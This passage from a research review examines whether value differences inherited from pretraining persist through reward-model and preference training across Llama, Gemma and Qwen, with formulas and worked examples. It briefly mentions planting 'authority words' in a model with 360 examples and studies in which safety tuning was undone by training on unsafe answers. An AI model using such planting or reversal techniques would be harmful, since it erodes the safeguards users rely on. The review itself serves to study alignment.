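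| Families compared | Training | Preference pairs | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Standard | 77,000 | Narrower but open |
| Llama and Gemma | Standard | 106,000 | Roughly closed |
| Qwen and the other two | Standard | 106,000 | Open |
| Llama and Gemma | Text-generation penalty, then standard | More than 630,000 | Open |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the text-generation penalty preserves inherited values along with the ability to write. This is plausible, but the models trained with the penalty also differed from their own in training data and probably in other settings. The penalty could also have reduced the differences between the two families, since it trained both to produce the same chosen responses. Training both families on the same 632,000 pairs, with and without the penalty, would show which effect it has. If the explanation is right, developers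 face a trade-off, because a method that helps a reward model judge unfamiliar responses would also preserve more of the base model's values.

Christian and colleagues call the inherited differences "surprisingly durable" in their abstract. Under standard training, however, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared after an eighth of one public dataset. The Qwen difference lasted through the runs, but nobody knows whether it would have survived the remaining seven eighths of the data. The differences also lasted in the models of Yang and colleagues, though perhaps only because of their method. All these runs used general preference data, which seldom involves a choice between freedom and love. A few hundred pairs written to target that choice might close the gap much faster, as the 360 examples that planted authority words in Gemma suggest. The inherited difference can outlast training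 that doesn't target it, which is a weaker kind of durability than resistance to deliberate correction.

### Language models trained on the same preferences

Reward models only score answers. In the study of honesty and kindness described earlier, Murthy and colleagues followed the language models themselves. The weights that they estimated come from a cognitive model of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses a reply by adding up three goals:

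total utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance.

Information is the log-probability that a listener would give to the speaker's true opinion after hearing the reply. Kindness is the number of stars the listener would expect. Appearance measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. Replies with higher total utility are more probable.

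The following invented example is for a cake that deserves one star, with the weight on appearance set to zero.

| Reply | Listener's probability for one star | Stars the listener expects | Utility, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Utility, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| "not amazing" | 0.3 | 2.2 | −0.52 | 0.84 |
| "amazing" | 0.001 | 4.8 | −4.57 | 0.12 |

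A speaker who cares mostly about information says "terrible", and one who cares more about kindness says "not amazing".

The Qwen models had 7 billion parameters and the Llama models had 8 billion. Training for each of the eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm began with one pass of supervised tuning on the dataset's chosen responses, followed by one pass of either direct preference optimisation or conventional reinforcement learning. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The gap between reward models similarly narrowed early and then levelled off.

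Most of the gap between Qwen and Llama lasted to the end. The clearest numbers are for the projected balance, which is 1 for a speaker who wants to seem purely informative and 0 for one who wants to seem purely kind. Under direct preference optimisation, Qwen quickly rose to almost 1 on both datasets, while Llama stayed more balanced. Under reinforcement learning, all four runs ended near 0.7. People scored between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on whether experimenters asked them to be informative, kind or both.

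The language models may have converged under reinforcement learning because a single reward model, ArmoRM, scored both models' answers and the penalty for departing from the starting model was very weak, at 0.001. ArmoRM, one of the ten leaderboard models that Christian and colleagues examined, is built on Llama 3, so Qwen may have moved towards values that came partly from Llama. Murthy and colleagues point out that ArmoRM's training data included parts of both preference datasets, which would also make the runs more alike.

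The starting model mattered in both studies, but their results for Qwen seem to conflict. Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama did. Christian and colleagues found that their Qwen-based reward model favoured communion much more than their Llama-based one. Both results could be right, because the models differ in size and making someone feel good is only one part of communion, but neither measure alone justifies describing a model family as "communal".

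### Which kinds of training erase a preference

The formula for a tuned model helps explain why the language models stayed apart. If both families reach the best solution for the same reward and the same β, then in each of them

ln(tuned(Freedom) / tuned(Love)) = ln(ref(Freedom) / ref(Love)) + (r(Freedom) − r(Love)) / β.

The last term is identical for the two families, so the gap between their log-ratios stays the same however strong the reward is. Suppose the log-ratios start at −0.69 and 0, and the reward favours "Freedom" by 3 with β = 1. They end at 2.31 and 3, still 0.69 apart. If "Freedom" and "Love" are the only possible answers, the share of "Freedom" rises from 33% to 91% in one family and from 50% to 95% in the other. Users would see the difference shrink from 17 percentage points to 4, which a researcher comparing only log-ratios would miss.

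The loss used in supervised tuning has no term that refers to the starting model. With enough examples, both families would reproduce the proportions in the data, and the gap between them would disappear on the questions the data covers. The standard loss for reward models has no such term either, so an inherited gap can last only where the preference pairs don't determine the scores.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues provide evidence that fits this prediction. They used survey questions on which two groups of respondents, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question and built 11 datasets in which the share of answers from the first group ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting from the pretrained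 versions.

On questions covered in training, all three model families followed the data and exaggerated its imbalance when they answered directly. The size of this exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the model family. On new questions, the models' answers shifted less, and they stopped changing as the training mixture approached its extremes.

To test how well further training removes a preference, Liu and colleagues first tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 on the different mixtures of party answers. Among the answers that matched one party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised tuning brought every copy to an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new training answers were Democratic. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed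 data with a clear majority for the other party to reach an even split. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, could not restore balance with any mixture. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward among its own answers, so it changes the model little when nearly all those answers are the same.

These preferences came from earlier tuning rather than pretraining, and the test used multiple-choice questions. But the contrast between methods suggests "identical training" is too broad. Two model families could converge after identical supervised tuning but remain different after identical preference training. With ordinary preference data, the "greatest thing ever" question is also much more like the new questions than the covered ones.

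### Whether a removed preference comes back

A gap that training has closed might reopen when a developer trains the models further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises one reason to expect this, the elasticity account of Ji and colleagues (2024). On this account, a tuned model tends to revert towards its pretrained state because pretraining uses far more data than tuning. This tendency should be stronger the further tuning has moved the model.

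Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested how quickly fine-tuned behaviour reverses. They took pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and taught them to follow instructions. In one experiment, they trained models to give safe answers and then trained them on unsafe ones. The share of safe answers soon fell back to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Brief training on harmless answers also largely removed misaligned behaviour.

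Their theory predicts that a behaviour is easier to reverse when the answers that express it are very similar. In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the others, the pull on the next token is

−s × (sum of squared probabilities among trained answers) + (1 − s) × (the same sum among other answers),

where s is the share of answers that show the trained behaviour. Suppose s is 0.9 and the other answers begin with ten equally likely tokens. If all the trained answers begin with the same token, the pull is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they too are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.08. In the experiments, safety did decline faster in models that had learned it from a fixed template than in models that had learned it from varied responses. This held even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A preference that a developer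 instils with one-word answers such as "Love" would be about as narrow as possible, so it may be especially easy to undo.

Reversing the training did not fully undo its effects. After the models' scores had returned to the starting level, Huang, Chen and Dong repeated the original training, and models that had received more of it the first time relearned the behaviour faster. Two models with the same score can therefore respond differently to further training. If the same holds for values, inherited differences could remain even when the measured gap between two reward models is zero.

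The experiments covered safety, misalignment and positive or negative sentiment, but not agency or communion. Most of them reversed a behaviour by teaching its opposite, which shows that the behaviour was fragile but not that pretraining pulled the model back. The loss of compassion for animals after helpfulness tuning, described earlier, could also reflect either fragility or a pull from pretraining. A closer test would train the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models whose gap had closed after 106,000 pairs on unrelated data. If the gap reopened in the same direction as before, the likely source would be pretraining or the companies' own tuning.

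### A fuller test

Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with settings that may have favoured inheritance. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction to them. For a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 parameters, their rank-32 correction has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4 million. The learning rate was also a twentieth of the one they used to plant authority words. Training all the parameters, or using a higher learning rate, might have closed the gap with less data.

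These studies give limited evidence that the remaining differences come from pretraining. Christian et al. and Murthy et al. started from instruction-tuned models, so the differences could come from the developers' own tuning. Itzhak et al. and Liu et al. started from pretrained models, but they measured cognitive biases and survey opinions rather than token-level rewards.

Researchers could run a stronger experiment by taking pretrained models of similar size from at least four or five families and giving them all the same supervised tuning. They would then train reward models from them on all 850,000 pairs of Unified Feedback, adjusting every parameter and repeating each run with several seeds. They would measure agency and communion after each stage, along with several other values chosen in advance, because training might remove the differences in one value but not in others. Even this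 would not identify which part of pretraining mattered. That would require pretraining the same model on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues dismiss as "costly and unrealistic", although it may be feasible for small models.

The last step would be to train assistants with the reward models and take the same token scores from those assistants, which Christian and colleagues did not do. The best design would pair each language model with each reward model, because an assistant can inherit a leaning from either one. In the invented example below, language models A and B start with log-ratios of −0.69 and 0 for "Freedom" over "Love". Reward model A scores "Love" 0.5 higher than "Freedom", and reward model B scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher than "Love".

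| Language model | Reward model | Final log-ratio, β = 1 | Final log-ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −1.19 | −5.69 |
| A | B | −0.19 | 4.31 |
| B | A | −0.50 | −5.00 |
| B | B | 0.50 | 5.00 |

Changing the language model shifts the result by 0.69 whether β is 1 or 0.1. Changing the reward model shifts it by 1 when β is 1 and by 10 when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small remaining gap between two reward models could therefore affect users more than the larger gap between the language models they came from.
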